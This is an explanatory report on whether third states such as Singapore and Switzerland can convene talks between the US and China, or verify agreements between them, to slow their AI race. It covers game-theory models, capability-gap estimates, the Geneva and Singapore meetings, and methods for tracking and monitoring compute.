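# Third-party states such as Singapore and Switzerland as mediators in AI races

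## What the AI race is and what an outside state can do about it

An AI race is a competition in which each side develops artificial intelligence faster, or with less caution, because it fears the other will get ahead. The United States and China are in such a race, with their companies competing to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Both governments have voiced growing concern about the technology's dangers as the race continues, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

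One proposed way to ease the pressure is to bring in a third state, a country that is neither one of the two leading AI powers nor a party to their dispute. Singapore and Switzerland are the obvious candidates because both have hosted talks between rivals for decades and neither is trying to build the leading models. Whether such a country can change the behaviour of two much stronger ones depends on why those two are racing.

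### Why two states that fear an accident may still hurry

A government considering whether to hold back its AI developers has to guess what its rival will do. If it waits and its rival does not, it loses ground and is no safer, because the rival's system may be the one that fails. Competitive pressure is the part of a state's haste that comes from this guess, and it leaves less time for safety work. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that many experts expect adequate safeguards to take years or decades of research, and that nations in a race may not have time to develop or evaluate them.

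Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of the problem. In each, states A and B can either restrain or race, where restraining means developing AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured what an AI race is worth to a government.

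| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the assurance game, both sides like joint restraint best. If A is certain that B will restrain, A gets 4 by restraining and only 3 by racing, so it has no reason to cheat. But if B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing, so doubt about B can lead A to race. If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, restraint is worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice only when p is above two-thirds. So two governments that both want the safe outcome will both race if each gives the other a 60 per cent chance of restraint, and each will take the other's racing as proof that its doubts were right.

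Trust can be enough here because it is the only thing missing. Once each side is confident enough that the other will keep the bargain, keeping it serves both sides' interests.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The prisoner's dilemma changes only the payoff for racing alone, from 3 to 5. A government might see the race this way if it believes that the first state with a much stronger system will gain lasting military or economic dominance. A now does better by racing whatever B does, getting 5 rather than 4 if B holds back and 2 rather than 0 if B races. Even complete confidence that B will hold back does not help, because that is when racing gives A its highest payoff. Both sides race and get 2 each, though they would get 4 each if both held back.

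Talk alone does not change those payoffs, but inspection might. Suppose inspectors discover a cheat with probability q, early enough that the other side starts racing too and both end up with 2. Racing alone is then worth 5(1 − q) + 2q, or 5 − 3q, which falls below 4 once q is greater than one-third. The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game again, in which each side does better by holding back if it trusts the other to do the same. This depends on early detection, which Wasil and colleagues define as detection before the cheating state has gained any meaningful advantage. A later discovery would leave the payoff for racing alone at 5.

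The model that fits the real contest probably depends on the subject. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) compares AI safety with the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow both wanted to prevent a nuclear launch by misunderstanding. Neither gained from the other's accident, so this was an assurance game. The paper also points out that many dangerous uses of frontier AI, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack, have military or intelligence value that neither government is likely to give up. Those uses look much more like the prisoner's dilemma. An outside state that brings only goodwill therefore has a better chance of helping the two governments prevent accidents than of helping them limit weapons.

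### Who leads, and by how much

The two sides are not equal, although both tables show them as equals. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single capabilities index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. In its data, which run to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The gap is the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score.

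Estimates from 2026 mostly stay near that average. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, estimated that V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, published the estimate in May in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results and included some that are not public. On one of the non-public tests, which involves translating programs from one programming language to another, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

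In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world soon afterwards but had slipped to ninth by September, The Korea Times reported. Also in July, the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, four to seven months behind closed frontier models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* (2026). When the institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on building attacks from known flaws in a web browser, however, it averaged 32.2 per cent, compared with 76.2 per cent for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts a later Chinese model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

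The newest reporting suggests that the gap may grow. At the end of November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is a projection, so it deserves less weight than the measurements. But the measurements may understate the American lead, because they use public release dates and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months for this, based on its author's personal estimate. Overall, six to nine months is a fair estimate of the gap.

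*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, measures the gap as a percentage rather than a length of time, and put it at around 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. The two kinds of figure are compatible, since a few points on a test can represent half a year of work, but each side can quote the one that suits it. The most careful public measurement so far comes from a US agency, which Beijing seems unlikely to accept as a referee.

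The governments also describe the contest in different terms. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan is subtitled "Winning the Race", which Werbach reads as a belief that the race can and should be won. Xi Jinping has urged China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, and a Chinese policy framework from the summer of 2025 calls AI "a new focus of international competition" as well as an engine of growth. Werbach takes the Chinese wording to mean a contest with no finishing line. On his reading, the US government talks as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, where the side that is alone in front gets the largest payoff. But these statements are weak evidence of what either government would do with a decisive lead.

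### What the lead does to restraint

A lead should make it easier for the side that holds it to be cautious. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed further. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them seemed to have a clear answer. She suggests that in practice the answer is always "larger", and she thinks the obstacle is more psychological than technical. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, illustrated this attitude when he put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*).

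There is a serious argument that this fear is mistaken. Leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute (the chips and computation that train and run AI) as Chinese ones. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, a think tank, that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) cuts that lead roughly in half. If Chinese labs make much of their progress by following American ones, an American slowdown would slow them too. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that what matters is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down.

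ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate on its own, without necessarily needing an agreement with China. If that is right, an outside state has less to do, but it would still be useful for two reasons. First, ChinaTalk concedes that the estimate of what distillation is worth rests on scarce evidence, and a government that doubts the estimate will want some assurance about its rival before it slows down. Second, American restraint would not prevent a Chinese AI accident.

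### What an outside state can offer

A third state can help in four ways.

- Convening means giving rivals a place and an occasion to meet. A friend does this when she asks two colleagues who no longer speak to the same dinner. In the assurance game, convening works on p, each side's confidence in the other.
- Verifying means checking whether each side does what it promised, as an official at a weigh-in puts both boxers on the same scales. It works on q, the chance of catching a cheat.
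- Hosting means keeping something that both sides need on the outsider's territory. Two farmers who share a harvester might store it in a third farmer's barn, so that neither can lock the other out. For AI, the shared thing could be a testing laboratory or a data centre.
- Brokering terms means helping to write the bargain itself, as an estate agent carries offers between buyer and seller and suggests a price in between.

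States can do some verification alone. Wasil and colleagues list the tools for this, known as national technical means, such as satellites that detect the heat of a large data centre. These tools can find a building but reveal little about the work inside. Inspections can reveal more, but they need the consent of the inspected state, which may find it easier to admit an inspector from a third country than one from its rival.

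A mediator would have to broker more than a decision to stop or continue. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on the computation used to train a model and asks when the parties should lift it. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for safe development, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The parties would have to negotiate the level of the cap, its duration and the notice period. Finke adds that the incentives to sign may be sensitive to the gap between the leader and the runner-up, and he assumes that states would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

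Diplomats distinguish between good offices and mediation. An outsider providing good offices helps rivals communicate, for example by offering a venue or carrying messages, but proposes no terms. A mediator also shapes the terms by passing on information, drafting proposals or offering inducements. Convening is a form of good offices, and brokering is a form of mediation. A government that moves from good offices to mediation takes a risk, because drafting a text gives it a position that one of the parties may resent.

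### Neutral Switzerland and non-aligned Singapore

Neutrality is the legal and political status of a state that stays out of other states' wars. Under international law, a neutral state may not join the fighting or let either side's armies cross its territory. Non-alignment is a policy of not joining either rival's camp. It carries no such legal duties, so a government can adjust it from one issue to the next. Neither is a promise to be impartial about AI, and the law of neutrality, which covers armed conflict, has no rules for a contest over technology.

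Switzerland has about nine million people and is permanently neutral, a status the European powers recognised in 1815. Geneva hosts the European headquarters of the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Swiss diplomats have represented American interests in Iran since 1980, after the two countries broke off relations. Switzerland's strong technical universities and its national supercomputing centre released an open language model, Apertus, in 2025. They built it for transparency and for use in many languages, and did not claim that it matched the most advanced models.

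Singapore is a city-state of about six million people, with less land than New York City. It became independent in 1965 and joined the Non-Aligned Movement in 1970. As a small trading port between larger neighbours, it has good reason to stay on good terms with everyone, and it specialises in hosting diplomatic meetings. The leaders of the United States and North Korea met there in 2018, and defence ministers gather there every year for the Shangri-La Dialogue. Its government's AI work has focused on models for Southeast Asian languages and on testing. Werbach names Singapore and the United Kingdom as the countries that have made evaluating AI systems central to their national strategies.

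Singapore and Switzerland don't expect to build the leading models because they are too small. Chinese labs have a vast home market and one-sixteenth of the American labs' compute, and they are still months behind. Singapore, with six million people, and Switzerland, with nine million, would start much further back. A state that isn't competing is more credible as a host, but it has fewer engineers who have worked on a frontier training run, which is a handicap for an inspector.

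### Five positions

Some people want third states to host talks, believing that meeting on neutral ground can build enough trust for the United States and China to slow down. Others want third states to verify agreements, because they think promises will not hold until inspectors from outside the contest can check them. A third group would put shared AI facilities on neutral soil, where neither power could control them alone. Sceptics of all these roles expect the two powers, whose presidents met in 2026, to settle the matter directly. A last group wants other states to stop acting as neutral helpers and form a coalition that presses both powers to slow down.

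## The case for convening talks on neutral ground

Supporters of convening think that the United States and China already have a reason to cooperate, because neither wants an AI catastrophe, but lack a safe way to talk about it. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped plan a meeting of AI scientists in Singapore in April 2025, told WIRED the following month that he thought the city was the right place because it gets along well with both East and West. He also said that Singapore knows it will not build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can) but will have to live with the results, so it wants the countries that will build it to talk to each other.

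Thomas Greminger runs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, which trains diplomats and military officers. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, Greminger (2026) points out that states with opposed world views have still dealt with shared threats, such as the thinning of the ozone layer. "The bar for cooperation need not be high," he writes, because a threat that the American and Chinese governments both recognise may be enough to start talks. He favours a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, an idea from the Strategic Foresight Group, in which states would agree on definitions of the extreme risks, minimum safeguards and ways to respond together. His argument supports talks more than it supports a neutral host, since a shared threat could also be reason enough to meet in Beijing.

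*Thank Switzerland for the China-US Tariff Truce*, an opinion piece in The Diplomat about trade talks, argues that "a neutral mediator lowers the diplomatic temperature" and helps leaders reconsider how much a compromise would hurt them at home.

### How a meeting could reduce the pressure to hurry

A host can help rivals cooperate without making them friends. In the assurance game, two governments already near the two-thirds threshold need only a modest gain in confidence that the other will show restraint, say from 60 to 70 per cent, to make restraint the better choice. The same gain would not change either government's best choice in the prisoner's dilemma.

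A convener can try to build that confidence in several steps, beginning with a neutral venue, so that neither side has to give way on location. A government that proposes a meeting, or flies to its rival's capital for one, can look ready to make concessions. According to The Diplomat, in the spring of 2025 Washington and Beijing each expected the other to give way first, and both faced domestic political pressure to be tough. When a third government sends the invitations, both sides can attend without either having proposed the meeting.

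Contact can also begin before either government acknowledges it. Diplomats call formal meetings between officials Track 1 and meetings between outside experts Track 2. In May 2024 American and Chinese experts held a closed-door Track 2 meeting on AI in Thailand. A former senior official and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, asked DefenseScoop (2024) to publish nothing until the meeting was over, to "protect the process". An expert at such a meeting can suggest an idea that a diplomat could not, because if the other side dislikes it, no government has made an offer or been refused. The host does not have to be strictly neutral, since Thailand is a treaty ally of the United States.

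The experts can then work towards a shared technical understanding of the risks. This matters because a government's promise reveals little about what it intends. In the assurance game, a government that has decided to race still does better if its rival restrains, getting 3 rather than 2, so it will promise restraint whatever it intends. An experiment is harder to fake, and if scientists from both countries can repeat a test in which a safeguard fails, each government learns something about AI without having to trust the other. It may also conclude that being far ahead with a system nobody can control is worth less than it had thought. If both governments come to value racing alone at 3 instead of 5, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

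Finally, the host can keep people meeting when relations are bad. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits "mutual interest, not mutual trust" with sustaining the think tank's Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security, which has been much more durable than official talks on AI. Participants in Brookings' long-running exchange with Tsinghua University in Beijing have explored new subjects before the two governments had fully developed their positions.

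### The first official talks

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Switzerland provided the setting for the talks but did not initiate them. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 that their experts should meet, and the two governments then spent months preparing, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

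According to the White House (2024), Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

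Each government published its own account of the meeting, and *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) compared the two. Both governments called the exchange constructive. The Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but did not say what misuse they meant. The Chinese objected to American "restrictions and pressure" in AI, while Washington was limiting China's access to advanced chips. According to the Chinese text printed in Commercial Times, they also wanted the United Nations to be the "main channel" for governing AI. Geopolitechs, a newsletter that translated the Chinese account, summed up the result as "no agreement or material outcome".

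The delegations came prepared for different discussions. The United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks and China brought foreign-policy experts, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which judged that the talks "failed to deliver meaningful progress". The official lists make the contrast slightly weaker, since China's science and industry ministries also attended, but the official who chaired for China handled relations with the United States. A host that had asked each side in advance whom it was sending, and why, might have caught this mismatch, while a host that only provides a venue can do nothing about it.

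Neither government had promised much. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* reported that a senior White House official said beforehand that the talks would lay the groundwork for later rounds and did not aim at a major deal. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from a Singapore think tank, valued the meeting as a precedent. By that standard, the failure came afterwards, when direct engagement on AI safety froze for two years, although an August 2024 Chinese press release, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, had pointed to a second round. Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up a new dialogue only when Trump visited China in May 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

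When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks may have made this statement easier to arrange, but the evidence that they led to it is thin. The American account, in the archive of The American Presidency Project, presents the leaders' statements on AI as "building on" the earlier dialogue. But the Geneva talks probably did not touch on nuclear decisions, according to Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’*. The idea was also already public before Lima, because a week after Geneva RSIS had proposed it as a subject for future talks. The statement changed little for the United States, which had already committed to keeping a human "in the loop" in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

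### What the scientists agreed in Singapore

Singapore's government convened scientists instead of national delegations on 26 April 2025, two months after the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration of the Paris AI summit. Tegmark told Euronews (2025) that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety" and that Singapore had been clever to show otherwise.

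More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the meeting that produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). The paper lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. All of them gave their views as individuals, so the document does not commit their employers or governments.

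The organisers chose a drafting method suited to finding common ground. A committee of eight, two of them from Tsinghua, prepared a consultation draft. It drew on the International AI Safety Report, which surveys the science and is backed by 33 governments, and on research agendas from companies and public agencies. The organisers sent the draft to every participant and revised it over several rounds of written and in-person comments to bring out points of broad consensus. These revisions were likely to remove points on which participants disagreed. The organisers also excluded research on AI policy, so participants could agree without deciding whether anyone should slow AI development.

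The result divides technical safety research into three areas:

- Risk assessment means measuring how likely and how severe a harm is. A researcher might test whether people with access to an AI model can plan a biological attack better than people without it.
- Development means building a system that does what its makers intend. They specify the behaviour they want, design the system and check the result against the specification.
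- Control means monitoring a system after it has been built and intervening when it misbehaves, for example by shutting it down.

The idea most relevant to the AI race is the "area of mutual interest", meaning research that a developer loses little by sharing with a rival. Song and colleagues compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but share safety information. Their examples for AI include reports of serious incidents, risk thresholds (levels of measured danger at which a developer has to act) and "certain verification mechanisms". They mostly use "verification" to mean checking that an AI system meets its specification, but they also suggest that mechanisms built into chips could help to check compliance with international agreements "across borders", if engineers can make them work. They add that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model may be too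 sensitive to share.

The scientists met again in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience, or preparing society for the failures and misuse that prevention doesn't stop. It also explained more clearly what the chip mechanisms are for, which is to let companies "or even state actors" prove they are keeping their commitments without exposing proprietary information.

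| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Date of meeting | 26 April 2025 | 18–19 May 2026 |
| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
| Research areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
| Committee members from Chinese institutions | 2 of 8 | 5 of 14 |
| Large Chinese technology companies among the contributors | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei |
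| US federal officials among the contributors | None | None |

These meetings are the best evidence for the claim about continuity. The first took place while the official AI dialogue was frozen, and all eight members of the original committee stayed on for the second, which four large Chinese companies joined. But neither edition had contributors from the US federal government, or from DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, which built two of China's strongest models. If governments' fears partly drive the race, the scientists' conclusions still have to reach the officials who hold those fears.

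Singapore also works with technical agencies in each country separately. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), whose staff helped run the 2026 meeting, has worked on a mapping of AI governance frameworks with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry. A mapping shows which requirements in one framework correspond to which in the other. A company that satisfies one framework can use it to see what else the other requires, and officials can find where they use the same word for different things. IMDA did a similar exercise with NIST, the US standards agency, in 2023.

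Two CAICT staff contributed to the 2026 Consensus. Its companion report on AI agents, systems that act with little human supervision, similarly compares governance in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union under each of ten principles. This work could save negotiators time if they ever draft a treaty, but it is not binding, and a government can complete a mapping without changing its rules.

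### The tariff truce as a model

American and Chinese negotiators next met in Geneva in May 2025, to discuss trade. The Swiss were more active this time, and the talks produced more. American tariffs on almost all Chinese goods had reached 145 per cent, and China had answered with 125 per cent. The Swiss foreign ministry contacted both governments to persuade them to meet, according to The Diplomat. In late April Karin Keller-Sutter, then the Swiss president, flew to Washington to press Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to talk. The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, spent two days in Beijing the same week.

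On 9 May Keller-Sutter and the economics minister, Guy Parmelin, met each delegation separately to settle the agenda and logistics. The negotiators then met at the Villa Saladin, which Switzerland normally reserves for its ambassador to the United Nations. No Swiss official joined the talks or drafted any text. After two days the two sides agreed to cut their tariffs for 90 days, the United States to 30 per cent and China to 10 per cent. Later that month Switzerland and Singapore co-sponsored a statement by 47 states at the World Trade Organization, urging the two powers to bring the pause back under the organization's rules.

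These events closely fit the theory of convening. Both governments wanted relief but neither wanted to ask for it, and Switzerland gave them a way to meet without asking. The Swiss left the terms to the negotiators, so they provided only good offices, although The Diplomat calls this mediation.

Good offices were enough partly because the two sides were bargaining over tariffs. These were already hurting both economies, so delay hurt both sides. Because importers pay tariffs at the border, each government could also see almost at once whether the other had cut its tariffs, and could restore its own if not. In prisoner's dilemma terms, cheating was almost certain to be caught. A promise to slow down a training run differs on both counts. The main danger of racing is an accident that may never happen, and a satellite can't show what a data centre is computing.

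It's also unclear how much Swiss neutrality mattered. The two governments held their next rounds of trade talks in London, Stockholm and Madrid, and Britain, Sweden and Spain are all NATO members. Switzerland's hardest contribution to replace was probably its work in April, when two ministers went to both capitals before any meeting had been arranged.

### Larger gatherings in Geneva

Switzerland is now offering Geneva for much bigger meetings on AI. The United Nations opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance there in July 2026. Albert Rösti, a Swiss minister, told participants that governance must put people at the centre, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). "Multi-stakeholder" means that companies, scientists and civil society take part alongside governments.

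A forum like this gives smaller states a hearing, but it is a poor place for two rivals to discuss anything sensitive. Meeting in Geneva also does not make a UN process neutral between them. At the 2024 talks, China asked for the UN to lead, and Keaten and Chan observed that this could sideline the United States. A host that wants to keep both powers' trust has to consider a meeting's format as well as its location.

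The Geneva AI Summit, on 21 and 22 June 2027, will be the fifth in a series of international summits, after Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) says the two priorities are using AI to drive prosperity for all and making its use trustworthy, responsible and safe. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The government has put Fabiola Gianotti in charge of carrying out these aims. She was director-general of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, until 2025.

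Swiss ministers make large claims for Geneva. Parmelin, by then president, called it "the epicentre of multilateralism" when he announced the summit (Swissinfo, *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Rösti called it "the natural home for this work" and said that Switzerland wanted to establish stable and effective processes for international dialogue (NDTV, *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*).

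The plans for the 2027 Geneva summit are more modest. It will cost about six million Swiss francs, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reports that heads of state and government will not meet, to limit costs, and that the organisers hope for lasting partnerships, specific projects and shared roadmaps. Leaving out the leaders may help the technical work, since officials preparing a leaders' summit tend to spend their time on the wording of a declaration. But the two presidents, who could commit their countries to a slowdown, will not meet there. The summit series also offers little continuity, because the host keeps changing and the United Arab Emirates takes over in 2028.

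### Whether any meeting has changed a decision

There is no public evidence that any of these meetings led a government or a company to delay, limit or cancel an AI system. The Lima statement comes closest, but it concerned who may order a nuclear strike, not how fast to build frontier models. Some effects may be private, as is expected in quiet diplomacy, so the claim that the meetings had such effects is hard to confirm or refute.

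The Singapore scientists' own findings fit the theory poorly. A year after the first edition, Bengio and colleagues write that investment in AI capabilities still outpaces safety efforts. They add that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. So the experts had a fairly good shared picture of the risks, but many developers did not act on it. Progress on risk thresholds has also been slow. The 2025 edition offered thresholds as an early example of something rivals could share, but the 2026 edition still lists agreed thresholds as a subject for research. Scientists from both countries accept that there should be thresholds but have not yet said where to set them.

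Supporters of convening reply that arms control also began with scientists' meetings, and that researchers from East and West had been meeting for six years before the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. This is a fair answer to anyone who expected the 2024 Geneva talks to produce a treaty by now, but it doesn't show that the scientists' meetings caused the 1963 treaty. Six years is also a long time in a race where the lead is measured in months. Bengio and colleagues warn that a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible within months or years.

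The meetings would be more likely to affect decisions if governments gave the scientists specific questions to answer. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly asked the Singapore group which test result should make a developer stop, or what each side should tell the other after a serious accident. The second question would be easier to start with because both governments would gain from an early warning, neither would have to give up a capability, and the 2025 and 2026 editions both treat incident reporting as a shared interest. A question about limits on training would be harder because any answer would have to include a way for each government to check the other's compliance.

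## The case for third states as verifiers

A limit on AI training would last only if the United States and China could each find out whether the other was keeping to it. Supporters of third-state verification think the two countries are badly placed to do all the checking themselves. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre might see model designs, customer data and perhaps military work. Beijing would have to assume that American intelligence agencies would learn about it all, and Washington would assume the same about a Chinese inspector. An inspector from Singapore or Switzerland would pose less of a risk, because neither country has a frontier AI project that could use the secrets.

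Researchers have worked out many ways to check an AI agreement but have written much less about who should do the checking. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the methods in eight proposals but leaves aside who would run the system and how the United States and China would confirm each other's enforcement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that the choice of verifier affects both a method's political viability and its security risk. The case for third states is therefore mostly an inference from what the methods need, and it is stronger for some methods than for others.

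### What an agreement could limit

The size of a training run is the easiest thing to write a rule about. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps a computer performs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text that bans runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times the 10^24 limit, so this treaty would halt frontier development. A milder agreement could use the same methods with higher limits, and two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the ban at 10^27.

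Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict these before training, so they measure computation instead. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), they rely on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently, while AI has no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome in advance.

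An agreement could also limit where chips may be. The draft treaty requires any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, AI chips made by the American company Nvidia, to be in a declared site open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at a realistic but optimistic efficiency, would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore reach the monitored range but would struggle to finish a banned run.

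Another possible rule would require companies to test a model before releasing it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of tests that measure how much a model would widen access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results showed an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to deal with it before releasing the model widely.

| Limit | Evidence for an inspector |
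|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Chip use, electricity use, network traffic, saved copies of the model |
| Location of chips | Factory and sales records, serial numbers, the buildings themselves |
| Release without testing | Test results, and proof that the tested model is the released one |

Whatever the rule, Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's work into confirming that a state's declarations are accurate and making sure that they are complete. A third state can do a great deal to check that declarations are accurate, but much less to find a secret data centre.

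### Keeping track of the chips

A chip register lists every large cluster and its contents. Under the draft treaty, each party would submit one within 120 days, giving locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. Each party would then update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, that three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the essential lithography machines.

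A full register also shows where a country's most valuable computers are, so a military planner could use it as a list of targets. That is a reason to leave it with an outsider. A third-state registrar could compare the two registers with factory records and report only the discrepancies, such as a serial number that appears in two places. Its staff could also fix tamper-evident seals to the racks and look after the cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, already does this kind of work. Scher and colleagues cite its figures of more than 23,000 seals, over 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors.

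Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method that times a chip's replies to trusted "landmark" servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The paper presents export controls as a chance to test methods that could later support an AI agreement. Beijing may see a tool developed for export controls as a way to enforce American sanctions, but it could find the tool more acceptable if a third state ran the landmark servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that anyone who extracted the secret key identifying a chip could fake its location, so the method also depends on protecting these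 keys.

Neither a register nor a landmark server will find chips that a state has hidden. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably find a site with about 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, which draws around ten megawatts. The smaller a site is below that size, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building. One automated classifier found every site above ten megawatts in its sample but missed every smaller one. If a state is actively hiding its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. They add that their estimate of what satellites can find rests on a single open study and that intelligence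 agencies may do better.

Singapore and Switzerland lack intelligence services comparable to those of the United States and China, so the two powers would have to do most of this searching themselves. A small state could still run a whistleblower channel. A Chinese engineer who reports a secret data centre to the CIA is a spy, as is an American engineer who reports one to Beijing. Reporting to an office in Geneva that both governments have recognised by treaty would be less drastic. The draft treaty requires its parties to protect such whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

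### Watching what the chips do

Knowing where the chips are does not reveal what they are computing. On the draft's assumptions, a banned run takes about 280,000 hours on one H100, or 28 hours on 10,000 of them. A site just large enough for satellites to find reliably could therefore cross the upper limit in little more than a day. A monthly inspection would probably miss the run, so monitoring has to be continuous.

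Electricity meters are one way to monitor a site continuously. Wasil and colleagues explain that inspectors could roughly estimate the number of operations from the energy reaching the site, but warn that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. A meter also can't easily distinguish a training run from the same chips serving millions of customers. It may be most useful for setting an upper limit on how much computing the operator has to explain.

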